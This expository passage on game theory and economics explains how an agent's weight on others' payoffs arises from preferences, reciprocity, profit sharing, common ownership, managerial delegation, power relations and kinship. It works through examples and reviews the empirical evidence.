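An agent can have a utility function without putting a constant weight on other people's payoffs. A student with a constant weight $w$ gives everything away when she loses fewer than $w$ points for each point her partner gains, and keeps everything when she loses more. Two of the patterns that Andreoni and Miller found fit this. Forty students always kept everything, and eleven gave each token to whichever person it was worth more to, which fits a weight of about 1. Another 25 always equalised the two payoffs, as if they were maximising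 the smaller one, and no constant weight leads to that. The other 57% of students matched none of these patterns exactly.

Even the forty selfish students may have put positive weight on others' payoffs. In four of the five sessions the lowest price of giving was 1/3, so a student with a weight of 0.3 would have kept everything, just as a student with a weight of zero would.

In the last session, students also faced choices in which they could only raise or lower both payoffs together. In one, a student could accept 1 dollar for herself and 13 for her partner, or reduce both in proportion, down to zero. In this part of the experiment, 23% of students had preferences that did not always increase with both payoffs, which Andreoni and Miller connect with jealousy. Someone may be generous when she has more than her partner and still resent having less.

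### Weights that depend on who is ahead

Two well-known models let the weight change at the point where the payoffs are equal. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed one of them in 1999. For two people, it is

$$U_i = \pi_i - \alpha\max(\pi_j - \pi_i, 0) - \beta\max(\pi_i - \pi_j, 0)$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how much the agent dislikes being behind and $\beta$ how much it dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that $\beta$ is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than $\alpha$.

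Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's model, from 2002, combines the agent's own payoff, the payoff of whoever has least, and the total:

$$U_i = (1-\lambda)\pi_i + \lambda\big[\delta\min(\pi_i, \pi_j) + (1-\delta)(\pi_i + \pi_j)\big]$$

$\lambda$ sets how much the agent cares about anything besides its own payoff, and $\delta$ sets how much of that concern goes to the worse-off person rather than to the total payoff. Sobel notes that both models are special cases of a weighted sum in which the weight depends on who has more. We can find the weights by collecting terms separately for the cases where the agent has more and where it has less, then rescaling so that the weight on the agent's own payoff is 1.

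| | Weight when ahead | Weight when behind |
|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt | $\beta/(1-\beta)$ | $-\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ |
| Charness and Rabin | $\lambda/(1-\delta\lambda)$ | $(1-\delta)\lambda$ |

With $\alpha = 1/2$ and $\beta = 1/3$ in Fehr and Schmidt's model, and $\lambda = 2/5$ and $\delta = 1/2$ in Charness and Rabin's, an agent who is ahead puts a weight of 1/2 on the other's payoff in both. Suppose Ada has 6 and Bo has 2, and she can give up 1 to raise his payoff by 3, which leaves them with 5 each. She does so in both models, because her utility rises from 4⅔ to 5 in the first and from 5.6 to 6 in the second.

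Now suppose Ada has 2 and Bo has 6, and she can pay 1 to destroy 4 of his. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, her weight is −1/3 and paying raises her utility from 0 to 0.5, so she pays. In Charness and Rabin's model, her weight is still positive, at 1/5. Paying would lower her utility from 3.2 to 1.4, so she doesn't. Researchers could not distinguish the two models with an experiment in which Ada was always ahead.

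Fehr and Schmidt's model also changes the prisoner's dilemma differently from a constant weight. As a constant weight rises, Ada becomes willing to cooperate with a defector before she is willing to cooperate with a cooperator. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, she never cooperates with a defector, because she would get 0 and Bo would get 5, when defecting would give them 1 each. If Bo cooperates, her utility is 3 if she cooperates and $5 - 5\beta$ if she defects, so she cooperates once $\beta$ reaches 2/5. If $\beta$ is above 2/5 for both owners, joint cooperation and joint defection are both equilibria, and the game never passes through Chicken.

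The ultimatum game gives some evidence that people put a negative weight on another's payoff when they are behind. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. According to Sobel, responders reject low offers, and do so less often as offers rise. A responder with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences and $\alpha = 1/2$ rejects anything below a quarter of the sum. In Charness and Rabin's basic formula all weights are positive, so responders would accept every positive offer. Charness and Rabin add a term for how the other player has behaved. A constant negative weight could also explain the rejections, but it would not explain why people give money to strangers who cannot reject it.

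Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, estimated preferences with a statistical model that covers both unequal payoffs and reciprocity. They derived the types of people from the data instead of fixing them in advance. They found three types that were stable over time, none of them purely selfish, and the types differed too much for an overall average to describe any of them well. All three valued the other person's payoff more when ahead than when behind. The first type was strongly altruistic and put a large weight on the other's payoff even when behind. The second was moderately altruistic. The third put a large negative weight on the other's payoff when behind and was otherwise selfish.

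### Caring about payoffs and caring about utilities

So far, Ada has cared about Bo's payoff. But if she is fond of him, she may care about how well things go for him as he sees it, which can include his feelings about her. Jamison (2011), in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, argues that someone who is glad that another player is happy should count that player's utility. He makes an exception for firms, which are likely to care about one another's profits but not the feelings that come from them. His model builds on work by the economist Theodore Bergstrom, who also made each person's utility depend on other people's utilities.

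With two people, caring about the other's utility instead of their payoff does not change the weight. If each adds a fraction $k$ of the other's utility to their own payoff, each still puts a weight of $k$ on the other's payoff. Even if one cares more than the other, Ada's weight does not depend on how much Bo cares about her. Her weight is the amount of her own payoff she could give up for each unit Bo gains and remain equally satisfied. Such a trade leaves her utility unchanged, so Bo's utility changes only by his gain in payoff, however much he cares about her.

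Jamison reports a result that seems to conflict with this. In his model, a player needs less altruism to cooperate with an egoist than with a fellow altruist. He argues that defection hurts an altruist less, because an altruist takes comfort in the defector's gain. But the result depends on how he scales the utilities. His altruists add half of their own payoff to half of the other's utility, while his egoists count their own payoff in full. Relative to their own payoff, his altruists therefore put a weight of 1 on an egoist's payoff and 1/2 on another altruist's. If altruists also count their own payoff in full, the two weights are equal.

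The model also breaks down if people care too much about each other. Suppose each of two people has a payoff of 1 and gives the other's utility a weight of 2. The only consistent utilities are then −1 for both, although each has a good payoff and values the other's happiness. Jamison imagines the players revising their utilities step by step as they take account of each other's, in which case the utilities go from 1 to 3 to 7 and keep growing. He excludes such cases by requiring the weight $k$ to be between −1 and 1 in the two-player model.

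With three people, the weight does change. Suppose Cleo opens a third shop, and each owner adds a fraction $k$ of the other two owners' utilities to their own payoff. Write $S$ for the sum of the three utilities and $P$ for the sum of the three payoffs. Then

$$U_i = \pi_i + k(S - U_i), \qquad\text{so}\qquad (1+k)U_i = \pi_i + kS$$

Adding up the three equations gives $(1+k)S = P + 3kS$, and therefore $S = P/(1-2k)$. At $k = 0.25$, $S$ is $2P$, and Ada's utility is

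$$U_1 = \frac{\pi_1 + 0.5P}{1.25} = 1.2\pi_1 + 0.4\pi_2 + 0.4\pi_3$$

Dividing by 1.2 gives a weight of 1/3 on each of the other payoffs, although Ada puts only 1/4 on each of the other utilities. The weight on payoffs is larger because Bo and Cleo also care about each other. If Ada's utility is held fixed and Bo's payoff rises by 1, Cleo's utility rises because Bo's does, Bo's rises further because hers does, and so on, until his has risen by 16/15 and hers by 4/15. Together they rise by 4/3, and Ada's weight of 1/4 on that total gives 1/3.

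For $n$ people who all care equally about one another, the weight is

$$w = \frac{k}{1-(n-2)k}$$

as long as $(n-1)k$ is below 1. A fourth owner would raise the weight to 1/2 with $k$ still at 0.25.

An agent can even put weight on the profit of someone she has no direct concern for. Suppose that, of the other two, Ada cares only about Bo's utility and Bo only about Cleo's, and each counts it at 1/2. Ada then puts a weight of 1/4 on Cleo's profit, and would give up money for Cleo without having any feelings about her. So even when a payoff weight comes purely from preferences, it may describe the feelings of a whole group rather than one person's feelings about another.

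### Segal and Sobel's theorem

The weights considered so far depend on who gets what. Experiments suggest that they also depend on how people came to get it. Sobel describes an ultimatum game in which the proposer offers to keep 80 and give the responder 20. Responders are more likely to reject this offer if the proposer could have offered an equal split than if the only alternative was to keep 20 and give 80. In both cases, accepting gives the responder 20 and the proposer 80, and rejecting gives both nothing.

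Sobel also reports an experiment by James Cox in which one person could send part of 10 dollars to another. The experimenters tripled whatever she sent, and the recipient could return some of it. In a second version, the experimenters made the same transfers themselves. Recipients tended to return more when the other person had chosen to send the money.

Segal and Sobel (1999), in *Tit for Tat*, show when a weighted sum can represent preferences of this kind. They adapt Harsanyi's aggregation theorem by replacing the observer with a player, and society's options with the player's own strategies. For two players, the main premises are these:

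- Each player has selfish preferences over gambles on their own outcomes, and a utility function $u_i$ represents them in the usual expected-utility way.
- In a given game, and for a given strategy of the opponent, the player can also rank their own strategies, including randomised ones. The ranking is continuous, and mixing two strategies with a third in the same proportion does not change their order.
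- If two of the player's strategies give the opponent the same selfish utility, the player prefers the one with the higher selfish utility for themselves.

It follows that the player ranks strategies by

$$u_i + a\,u_j$$

The third premise implies that a player is indifferent between two strategies if both players' selfish utilities are the same under each. As in Harsanyi's theorem, this leads to a weighted sum of those utilities. The premise also allows a positive coefficient on $u_i$, which we can rescale to 1.

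The number $a$ can be positive, negative or zero. The premises apply to one game and one opposing strategy at a time, so the theorem gives one $a$ for when Ada expects Bo to cooperate and a separate $a$ for when she expects him to defect. *A characterization of intrinsic reciprocity* (Segal and Sobel, 2008) uses a version for any number of players, in which the weights depend on the whole pattern of play that a player expects.

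An example from the first paper shows how far this departs from ordinary game theory. Two people cook dinner together. The first brings beef or pheasant and the second brings red or white wine, with these selfish utilities:

| | Red wine | White wine |
|---|---|---|
| **Beef** | 15, 30 | 9, 10 |
| **Pheasant** | 20, 20 | 10, 20 |

A selfish first player always brings pheasant. But suppose the weight he puts on the second player's utility depends on which wine he expects her to bring. He likes red better, so if he expects red he is grateful, and with a weight above 1/2 he brings beef to please her. If he expects white he is resentful, and with a weight below −1/10 he brings beef to spoil her meal. If she picks the wine by tossing a coin, he may feel neither gratitude nor resentment and bring pheasant. Beef is then his best reply to red and to white, but not to a coin toss between them. This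 is impossible with fixed utilities for outcomes, because a strategy that does better against each wine also does better against any mixture of the two.

Segal and Sobel add a condition under which $a$ rises with the niceness of the opponent's strategy. One measure of niceness is the most the player can earn against that strategy. In the shops' dilemma, Ada can earn up to 5 if Bo cooperates and only 1 if he defects, so cooperating is nicer. If both owners put a weight of 3/4 on a cooperator's profit and 0 on a defector's, joint cooperation and joint defection are both equilibria. Fehr and Schmidt's model does not include intentions, but it can give the same two equilibria for a different reason.

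Each shop in the dilemma has only two strategies, so one choice reveals only whether its weight is above or below some threshold, unless the shop is indifferent. Segal and Sobel point out in the 2008 paper that a richer set of strategies can determine the weight uniquely, once we fix the scales of the two utility functions.

### Whether a changing weight is still a preference

Harsanyi's framework doesn't obviously allow for weights like these. His utility function $X_i$ gives one value to each outcome, so a split of 80 and 20 must have the same value whether or not an equal split was available. We could describe the outcome more fully, for example as "20 for Ada after Bo passed up an equal split". Sobel calls this logically possible but hardly useful, because the description of an outcome would have to include the entire game and what the players expected to happen. No outcome would then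 occur in two different games, and Ada's choices in one game wouldn't help us predict her choices in the next.

An agent's weight can change while the parameters that determine it stay fixed. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, Ada's weight changes sign when she falls behind, but her $\alpha$ and $\beta$ do not change. Similarly, someone who repays kindness may have a fixed schedule that assigns a weight to each way another person might treat her. It seems reasonable to call this schedule her preference, and the weight its result in a particular situation, provided that someone can write the schedule down before seeing what she does.

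That condition is hard to meet. Segal and Sobel prove that a weight exists for each situation, but their theorem does not determine its size. Several economists have proposed formulas for the weight, but Sobel notes that nobody had identified which assumptions about observable behaviour would single out the best one. Without a formula, he says, the theory makes few definite predictions.

The reason a weight changes also matters. Sobel distinguishes intrinsic reciprocity, in which people return kindness even when doing so leaves them worse off, from instrumental reciprocity, in which they return it to gain something later. If Ada helps Bo after he has helped her, and would do so even if she were closing her shop the next day, her preferences have changed. If she helps him so that he keeps helping her next month, her weight on his payoff stands for future income, and the structural reading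 fits better.

### Sympathy, commitment and rules

In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen questioned whether all unselfish behaviour comes from preferences, and he separated sympathy from commitment. If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you feel sick, your concern is sympathy, because the other person's suffering lowers your own welfare. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment. People who act from commitment may knowingly choose an option that is worse for them than another available one.

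Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. When the first boy complains that this was unfair, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since he got the small one. The second boy treats this hypothetical choice as a sign of what the first boy wants, but the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of politeness while still preferring the large one.

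Sen's 1974 paper *Choice, Orderings and Morality* applied a similar idea to the prisoner's dilemma. People may do better if they all act as if they had preferences that they do not have. Suppose Ada and Bo care only about their own profits, but both follow a local custom of treating a neighbour's dollar as worth 75 cents. Both then cooperate, and each earns 3 instead of 1. Either could earn 5 by dropping the custom while the other kept to it, so self-interest alone does not explain why they follow it.

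The weight of 3/4 in this case summarises a rule that Ada follows. This is a third way to read a weight, besides affection and income. If both players cooperate, the formula gives Ada a utility of $3 + \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 3 = 5.25$, but she earns only 3, and Bo's profit gives her no satisfaction. The utility correctly predicts her choice in the advertising game, but it doesn't measure how well off she is. She might still refuse if Bo asked for a gift of money, since the custom might cover only shared expenses.

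The philosopher Daniel Hausman replies that Sen uses the word "preference" for too many different things. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), he proposes reserving it for a total comparative evaluation, a ranking that takes into account everything the agent considers relevant, including moral rules and social customs. If Ada considers her profits, her feelings and the custom, and decides that she should pay, she prefers to pay. Commitment is one of the reasons for her preference and does not compete with it.

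Hausman's usage is close to Harsanyi's, whose utility functions can also include a sense of fairness, and it is simpler for predicting what people do. But it only renames Sen's distinction. We still have to look at Ada's reasons for her ranking to know whether she gains when Bo's shop prospers, or whether she would still help him if the custom died out.

Some evidence on charitable giving is better explained by people following rules than by their concern for the recipients. A donor who cares only about how much the recipients have should not give more just because other people do, but Sobel cites experiments in which people gave more when others gave more. This agrees with the economist Robert Sugden's model, in which people feel obliged to contribute, and feel more obliged the more others contribute.

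A rule can also lead to choices that no weight explains. Suppose the advertising campaign already has all the money it needs, so a further contribution from Ada would cost her 1 and bring Bo nothing. By Segal and Sobel's third premise, she keeps the money, whatever her weight on his profit and however that weight changes with his behaviour. But if her rule is to pay her share, she may contribute anyway. Hausman can still say that she prefers to contribute, but the weighted formula cannot express that preference.

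## Weights set by contracts, ownership and kinship

When a weight comes from an agent's situation, an observer can often calculate it from a contract or a share register, without watching the agent make any choices.

### Sharing profits

The 60/40 contract between Ada and Bo is one case of a general formula. Suppose each owner passes on a fraction $t$ of their shop's profit to the other. Ada's income is then

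$$(1-t)\pi_1 + t\pi_2 = (1-t)\left(\pi_1 + \frac{t}{1-t}\,\pi_2\right)$$

so her weight on Bo's profit is

$$w = \frac{t}{1-t}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad t = \frac{w}{1+w}$$

If each owner passes on 20% to the other, the weight is 1/4, the lower threshold in the shopkeepers' game. At 40% the weight is 2/3, the upper threshold. At 50% it is 1, and above 50% each owner has a bigger stake in the other's shop than in their own.

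The fractions need not be equal. If Ada passes on $t_1$ and Bo passes on $t_2$, her weight is $t_2/(1-t_1)$. It rises with both the share she receives and the share she gives away, because giving leaves her with a smaller stake in her own shop, so mutual sharing is more effective than one-sided sharing. If only Ada shared her profit, she would have to give Bo two thirds of it to raise his weight to 2/3. If he also gives her 40% of his, she needs to give him only 40% of hers.

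Owners in larger groups have to share more of their profit to reach the same weight. When each of $n$ owners divides a fraction $t$ of their profit equally among the others, the weight on each of the others is $t/[(n-1)(1-t)]$. Three owners who each pass on 40% have weights of 1/3. To reach 2/3, they would each have to pass on 57%, and eleven owners would each have to pass on 87%.

The formula also requires the contract to share the quantity that $\pi$ measures. Suppose Ada and Bo share their sales revenue but each pays their own costs. Ada then keeps 60% of her revenue but pays all of her advertising bill, so her income is no longer a weighted sum of the two profits.

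### Payments promised before play

Instead of sharing profits, the owners could each sign a binding promise, before the month begins, to pay the other 2,000 dollars for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each has 3. If only Ada cooperates, her shop earns nothing but she collects 2 from Bo, who keeps 3 of his 5. If both defect, nobody pays. The incomes are the same as under the 60/40 contract, so a weight of 2/3 describes them too. In this game, promising $x$ thousand dollars has the same effect as sharing a fraction $x/5$ of profits, which makes the weight $x/(5-x)$.

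Each promise changes only the recipient's incentives. Ada owes Bo the money if he cooperates, whatever she does herself, so her reason to cooperate comes from Bo's promise to pay her and not from her own promise.

The promises and the profit share can lead to different choices in another game. When the advertising campaign is already fully funded, a further contribution costs Ada 1 and brings Bo nothing. She keeps her money under the profit share but contributes under the promises, because Bo has to pay her 2 for doing so. A weight calculated from the promises in the first game would therefore give the wrong prediction in the second.

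Being able to make promises does not guarantee a good outcome either. In 2005 the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed that players who can make binding offers of payments, which depend on everyone's strategies, sometimes end up with an inefficient outcome. This can happen even when contracts cost nothing to write and the players know all the payoffs. Players can use promises to steer each other towards outcomes that are good for everyone, but also towards outcomes that suit themselves.

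### Shareholders in common

Two firms can have weights on each other's profits without a contract between them if the same investors own parts of both. Most later work uses the framework from *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000), which separates a shareholder's financial interest in a firm, meaning a share of its profits, from the shareholder's control over what the firm does.

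Suppose investor A holds 60% of firm 1 and nothing of firm 2, while investor B holds 40% of each. A's investments earn $0.6\pi_1$ and B's earn $0.4\pi_1 + 0.4\pi_2$. The model assumes that firm 1's manager maximises an average of these two amounts, weighted by each investor's control. If control is proportional to shares, the manager maximises

$$0.6(0.6\pi_1) + 0.4(0.4\pi_1 + 0.4\pi_2) = 0.52\pi_1 + 0.16\pi_2$$

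Dividing by 0.52 gives a weight of 0.16/0.52, or about 0.31, on firm 2's profit. In general, if shareholder $i$ owns a share $s_{if}$ of firm $f$ and has control $\gamma_{if}$ over it, firm $f$'s weight on firm $g$ is

$$w_{fg} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{if}\,s_{ig}}{\sum_i \gamma_{if}\,s_{if}}$$

Investor A wants the firm to ignore firm 2, while investor B, who owns equal shares of both firms, wants it to use a weight of 1. The weight of 0.31 is a compromise that neither wants. If the two firms faced the shopkeepers' choice about advertising, this weight would be just enough to turn their prisoner's dilemma into Chicken.

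The result depends heavily on the assumption about control, which is much harder to observe than ownership. The table shows the weight under four assumptions that economists have used or considered.

| Control over firm 1 | Weight on firm 2's profit |
|---|---|
| The majority shareholder decides | 0 |
| In proportion to the square of each holding | 0.23 |
| In proportion to each holding | 0.31 |
| Equal for every shareholder | 0.40 |

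The first assumption is arguably the most natural when a firm has a majority owner like A. Vravosinos (2025), in *Corporate control under common ownership*, calls it reasonable to model such a firm as maximising that shareholder's wealth. But most large firms have no majority owner, and researchers usually assume proportional control.

That assumption has an odd consequence when ownership is spread out. If A sells the 60% stake to sixty people who each buy 1% and own nothing of firm 2, the weight jumps from 0.31 to 0.96, because the formula gives sixty small holdings very little control. Yet B's holdings have not changed, and 60% of firm 1 still belongs to people with no interest in firm 2. Vravosinos thinks small shareholders may lose their influence in this way, but may instead keep some as a group. He proposes a model in which shareholders bargain over the firm's strategy, and their power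 can depend on market conditions, on what rival firms do and on their stakes in those rivals. If he is right, shareholdings alone don't determine the weight, which may change when demand changes even if nobody trades a share.

### Whether managers act on these weights

A weight calculated from shareholdings is a prediction about how a manager will behave. Ederer and Tecu (2025) review the evidence, including several of their own studies, in *Common Ownership: A Guide for Antitrust Practitioners*. They report that the average weight implied by shareholdings among the large American companies in the S&P 500 rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017. This average assumes proportional control and includes pairs of firms that don't compete with each other.

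The best-known evidence that such weights affect prices comes from airlines. Tecu, José Azar and Martin Schmalz found that fares were higher on routes where the airlines shared more owners. They also used a merger of two asset managers, which raised common ownership for reasons unrelated to fares. Critics object that their measure of common ownership includes the airlines' market shares. An airline that cuts its fares gains passengers, so fares also affect the measure. Ederer and Tecu report that some critics think this could explain the entire result, but that a later study that directly modelled competition between the airlines supported the original finding.

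Some researchers have tried to infer from market data the weight firms actually put on rivals' profits. A study of breakfast cereals found that prices fit better with firms maximising their own profits than with the full weights implied by shareholdings, though it could not rule out smaller positive weights. A study of airlines found evidence of positive weights, but with much smaller effects than the full weights would produce. In another airline study, the best-fitting model had airlines using the full weights when deciding which markets to enter and a weight of zero when setting fares. If that is correct, a firm can use different weights for different decisions, perhaps because shareholders have more say over where an airline flies than over its daily fares.

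It is also unclear how a shareholder's interests would influence the people who make these decisions. Hemphill and Kahan (2019) conclude in *The Strategies of Anticompetitive Common Ownership* that most of the proposed mechanisms are implausible or lack significant empirical support, partly because institutional investors have only weak incentives to raise the value of their portfolios.

Executive pay is one possible mechanism that researchers can observe. Ederer and three colleagues found that the chief executive's wealth depended 10.5% less on the firm's performance at the 75th percentile of common ownership than at the 25th. In their model, common owners tolerate weak incentives. A manager who gains little from cutting costs competes less hard, which also benefits the owners' other firms. The manager need not know who owns the rivals, so the firm may act as if it valued the rivals' profits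 even though nobody has told the manager to do so.

Thomas Schneider of the University of Oklahoma, however, reports in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Executive Incentives Under Common Ownership* that firms in which the three largest asset managers hold bigger stakes are more likely to reward executives for outperforming rivals. The share of firms with such rewards rose from under a third in 2010 to nearly two thirds in 2021. Such a reward gives an executive a negative weight on the rival's results. The two studies measure different features of pay and could both be right, but Schneider's finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that these investors use bonuses to make executives care about rivals' profits.

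Tian (2026), in *Common Ownership and Perceived Competition Networks*, looked instead at which competitors firms name in their annual reports. When the overlap in ownership was one standard deviation higher, a firm was 17.9 percentage points more likely to drop a competitor from its list. Firms also dropped competitors more often when the overlap rose because two investors had merged. The results suggest that managers stop seeing commonly owned firms as important rivals. That could soften competition, but a manager can ignore a rival without putting a positive weight on its profit.

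Estimates of the economy-wide cost cannot settle the question, because they assume what firms maximise. *Common ownership in the U.S. economy*, written for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth by the researchers behind one such estimate, says their model cannot detect which objective firms pursue. Taken together, the evidence makes a weight of zero in every industry look unlikely but gives little support for using the formula's full weights to predict prices.

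The dispute has also reached the courts. In 2024 a group of American states sued the asset managers BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, alleging that they had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce output. Vanguard settled in February 2026 for 29.5 million dollars and, according to Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026), promised not to use its shareholdings to direct companies' business strategies. *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that in November a federal judge narrowed the case against the other two but let some claims go ahead. Because the states also allege direct pressure on the companies and an agreement among the investors, a verdict may not show whether the coal companies' managers put weight on rivals' profits of their own accord.

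In the formula, Vanguard's promise lowers its control $\gamma$ and leaves its shares $s$ unchanged. If investor B gave up all control over firm 1 in the same way, firm 1's weight on firm 2 would fall from 0.31 to zero, although B would still own 40% of both firms.

### Hiring a manager with a different objective

An owner who wants only profit can have good reason to reward a manager for hurting a rival. In the 1980s, John Vickers, Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Steven Sklivas showed that an owner may earn more by hiring a manager who pursues something other than profit, because rivals change their plans in response. Economists call this strategic delegation.

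Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs. Each chooses a quantity, and the price is $12 - q_1 - q_2$. Economists call this Cournot competition. If both managers maximise their own firm's profit, each firm produces 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

Now let the owner of firm 1 tie the manager's pay to $\pi_1 + \theta\pi_2$. The manager's best reply to firm 2's quantity is

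$$q_1 = \frac{12 - (1+\theta)q_2}{2}$$

With $\theta = -1$, the manager maximises firm 1's lead over firm 2 and produces 6 units whatever firm 2 does. Firm 2's best reply is to cut its output to 3. The price falls to 3, firm 1 earns 18, and firm 2 earns 9. The owner has gained 2 by giving the manager a weight of −1 on firm 2's profit, although the owner's own weight on it is zero and the owner would be just as pleased with 18 if firm 2 earned more.

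The contract works only because firm 2 knows about it and responds. If firm 2 had kept producing 4 units, firm 1 would have earned 12, which is less than the original 16. The owner also has a reason to change the contract secretly, because once firm 2 has committed itself to 3 units, firm 1 would do best to produce 4.5 and earn 20.25. If firm 2 suspects such a change, firm 1 loses its advantage.

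If both owners write such contracts, their firms earn less in total than if neither did. In the equilibrium where both owners choose the same weight, that weight is −1/3, and each firm produces 4.5 units and earns 13.5. There are other equilibria, such as a weight of −1 for one manager and 0 for the other, but in every equilibrium the two firms earn 27 in total, compared with 32 under ordinary managers.

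The best weight can change sign depending on whether firms choose quantities or prices. Fershtman and Judd, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, found that owners pay managers more than the marginal profit from their decisions when firms choose quantities, but less when they choose prices. An aggressive manager is useful in the first case because a firm that expects its rival to produce more will usually cut its own output. When firms choose prices, the owner prefers a manager who is reluctant to undercut, since a rival that expects this will usually raise its own price.

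Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, showed that if owners have enough power over their managers' incentives, the outcome is the same whether the managers choose prices or quantities. Suppose the two products are imperfect substitutes, with firm 1's price equal to $12 - q_1 - \tfrac12 q_2$ and firm 2's given by the same formula with the quantities swapped. If the managers choose quantities, the owners give them weights of −1/5 on the rival's profit. If the managers choose prices, the weights are +1/3. Both products sell for 4.5 either way. An observer who read these weights as attitudes would conclude that the first pair of managers were spiteful and the second pair kind, although all the owners and managers want only money.

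It is less certain that owners write contracts for this purpose. *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) tested the theory's predictions on pay data and did not confirm them. Owners may also compare a manager with rivals for other reasons, such as judging how much of a fall in profit was the manager's fault when the whole industry has a bad year.

### Acting on someone else's utility

In strategic delegation, a manager acts on a weight because the manager is paid to. De Luca (2023), in *Power Relations in Game Theory*, starts from a relation of power, in which a player who obeys another takes the other's utility into account. Each player's utility is a weighted average of the utilities the players would have without outside influence, with coefficients that add up to 1. If Bo's coefficient in Ada's utility is $c$, her own is $1-c$, and her weight on his payoff is $c/(1-c)$. This has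 the same form as the formula for sharing profits, although the players don't transfer any profit.

De Luca's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players normally defect and spend five years in prison. If the first player's utility gives a weight of 1 to their own payoff and 1/2 to the second player's, the first player cooperates and spends six years in prison, while the second defects and goes free.

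Power can also pass along a chain. Suppose a director has a coefficient of 1/2 in a manager's utility, and the manager has half the influence over a clerk. Half the manager's influence comes from the director, so the clerk's utility is 1/2 the clerk's own payoff, 1/4 the manager's and 1/4 the director's. If the clerk's own payoff is rescaled to have a weight of 1, the clerk puts a weight of 1/2 on each superior's payoff, even if the director has never given the clerk an order.

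De Luca deliberately doesn't ask where these preferences come from. He stresses that power in his model affects players' choices but doesn't change the real outcomes, such as years in prison. In Harsanyi's terms, the power relation changes the utility function $X_i$ but not the outcome function $Y$. So although De Luca models a social structure, his weight is closer to a preference than the weight in a profit-sharing contract is.

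The clerk's reason for obeying could change this. If he obeys because the manager would otherwise fire him, the weight stands for the wages he would lose, and a full description of the outcomes would include them. If he obeys out of loyalty, he might keep obeying after the manager lost the power to fire anyone. In *Mapping Power Relations* (De Luca, 2025), the weights can also be hypothetical. One of its measures of power is how much a player's payoff would change if another player switched from trying to help them to trying to harm them. This measures what the other player could do, whatever they currently want.

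### Hamilton's rule

Biologists have a weight that depends on family ties. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton published a condition for when natural selection favours an animal that helps a relative at a cost to itself:

$$rb > c$$

Here $c$ is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and $b$ is the number the relative gains. Relatedness, $r$, measures how much more likely the relative is than a random member of the population to carry a copy of the same gene. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

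If material payoffs are numbers of offspring, helping changes $\pi_{\text{self}} + r\,\pi_{\text{relative}}$ by $rb - c$. Hamilton's rule is therefore the weighted formula with relatedness, $r$, as the weight. Suppose that by sharing food an animal raises one fewer offspring ($c = 1$) and a relative raises three more ($b = 3$). Selection favours sharing with a full sister, for whom $rb$ is 1.5, and works against sharing with a cousin, for whom it is 3/8.

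The rule is about which genes become more common. A gene that causes an animal to help its sister reduces the number of copies the helper passes on, but the sister may carry the gene too and pass on more. The animal doesn't have to know who its relatives are or want anything, so the rule applies to bacteria as well as birds. Many birds feed whatever chick begs in their nest, which works well as long as the chicks are their own. When a cuckoo lays an egg there, the parents feed the unrelated chick just as they would feed their own.

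Even as a prediction about genes, the weighted formula can give the wrong thresholds when the cost of helping depends on what the relative does. Suppose the shops' payoffs are numbers of offspring, and an animal with a rare gene for cooperation has a probability $r$ of meeting a relative with the same gene. It then has $3r$ offspring on average, while defectors have 1, so the gene spreads when $r$ is above 1/3, whereas the weighted formula gives a threshold of 1/4. Once everyone cooperates, animals with a rare gene for defection have $5 - 4r$ offspring on average, while cooperators have 3. Cooperation therefore survives when $r$ is above 1/2, but the weighted formula gives 2/3.

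The formula gives the wrong result because it treats the relative's behaviour as fixed, when a gene that makes one animal cooperate is likely to make its relative cooperate too. The biologist Alan Grafen made this point in 1979 about relatives playing hawk–dove. In Anil and Bala's game, where cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, both methods give a threshold of 1/2.

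Selection may also produce real preferences. Natural selection may be part of the reason Ada loves her sister, but she still loves her for her sister's own sake, and that love is a preference in the ordinary sense. We also can't infer the strength of such love from $r$, since parents can love an adopted child as much as a biological one.

### What changes the weight

Apart from obedience, whose cause De Luca leaves open, each of these weights comes from a transfer of money, a rule about control or pay, or a process of selection, and changes when its source changes. If Ada and Bo cancel their contract, their weights fall to zero the next month, however well they know each other. If investor B sells half of the stake in firm 2, firm 1's weight falls from 0.31 to 0.15, even if its manager feels the same about firm 2 as before. Weights due to kinship change much more slowly, because selection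 takes generations to respond to a change in how closely neighbours are related.

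## Weights derived from how much one actor depends on another

Firms often need each other without owning shares in each other or splitting their profits. An app developer may have no stake in the company that runs the app store, yet it would lose most of its business if the store removed its apps. No contract or share register gives a weight in such a case. Pant and Yu try to calculate one, their interdependence coefficient $D$, from what each actor needs and how easily it could get those things elsewhere.

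### From a diagram to a coefficient

The method starts with i* (pronounced "i-star"), a language Yu introduced in his 1995 doctoral thesis for drawing diagrams of organisations. An i* diagram shows actors, the goals they pursue and how they depend on each other. Each dependency links an actor that needs something to an actor that provides it. The thing needed can be a goal, a task or a resource.

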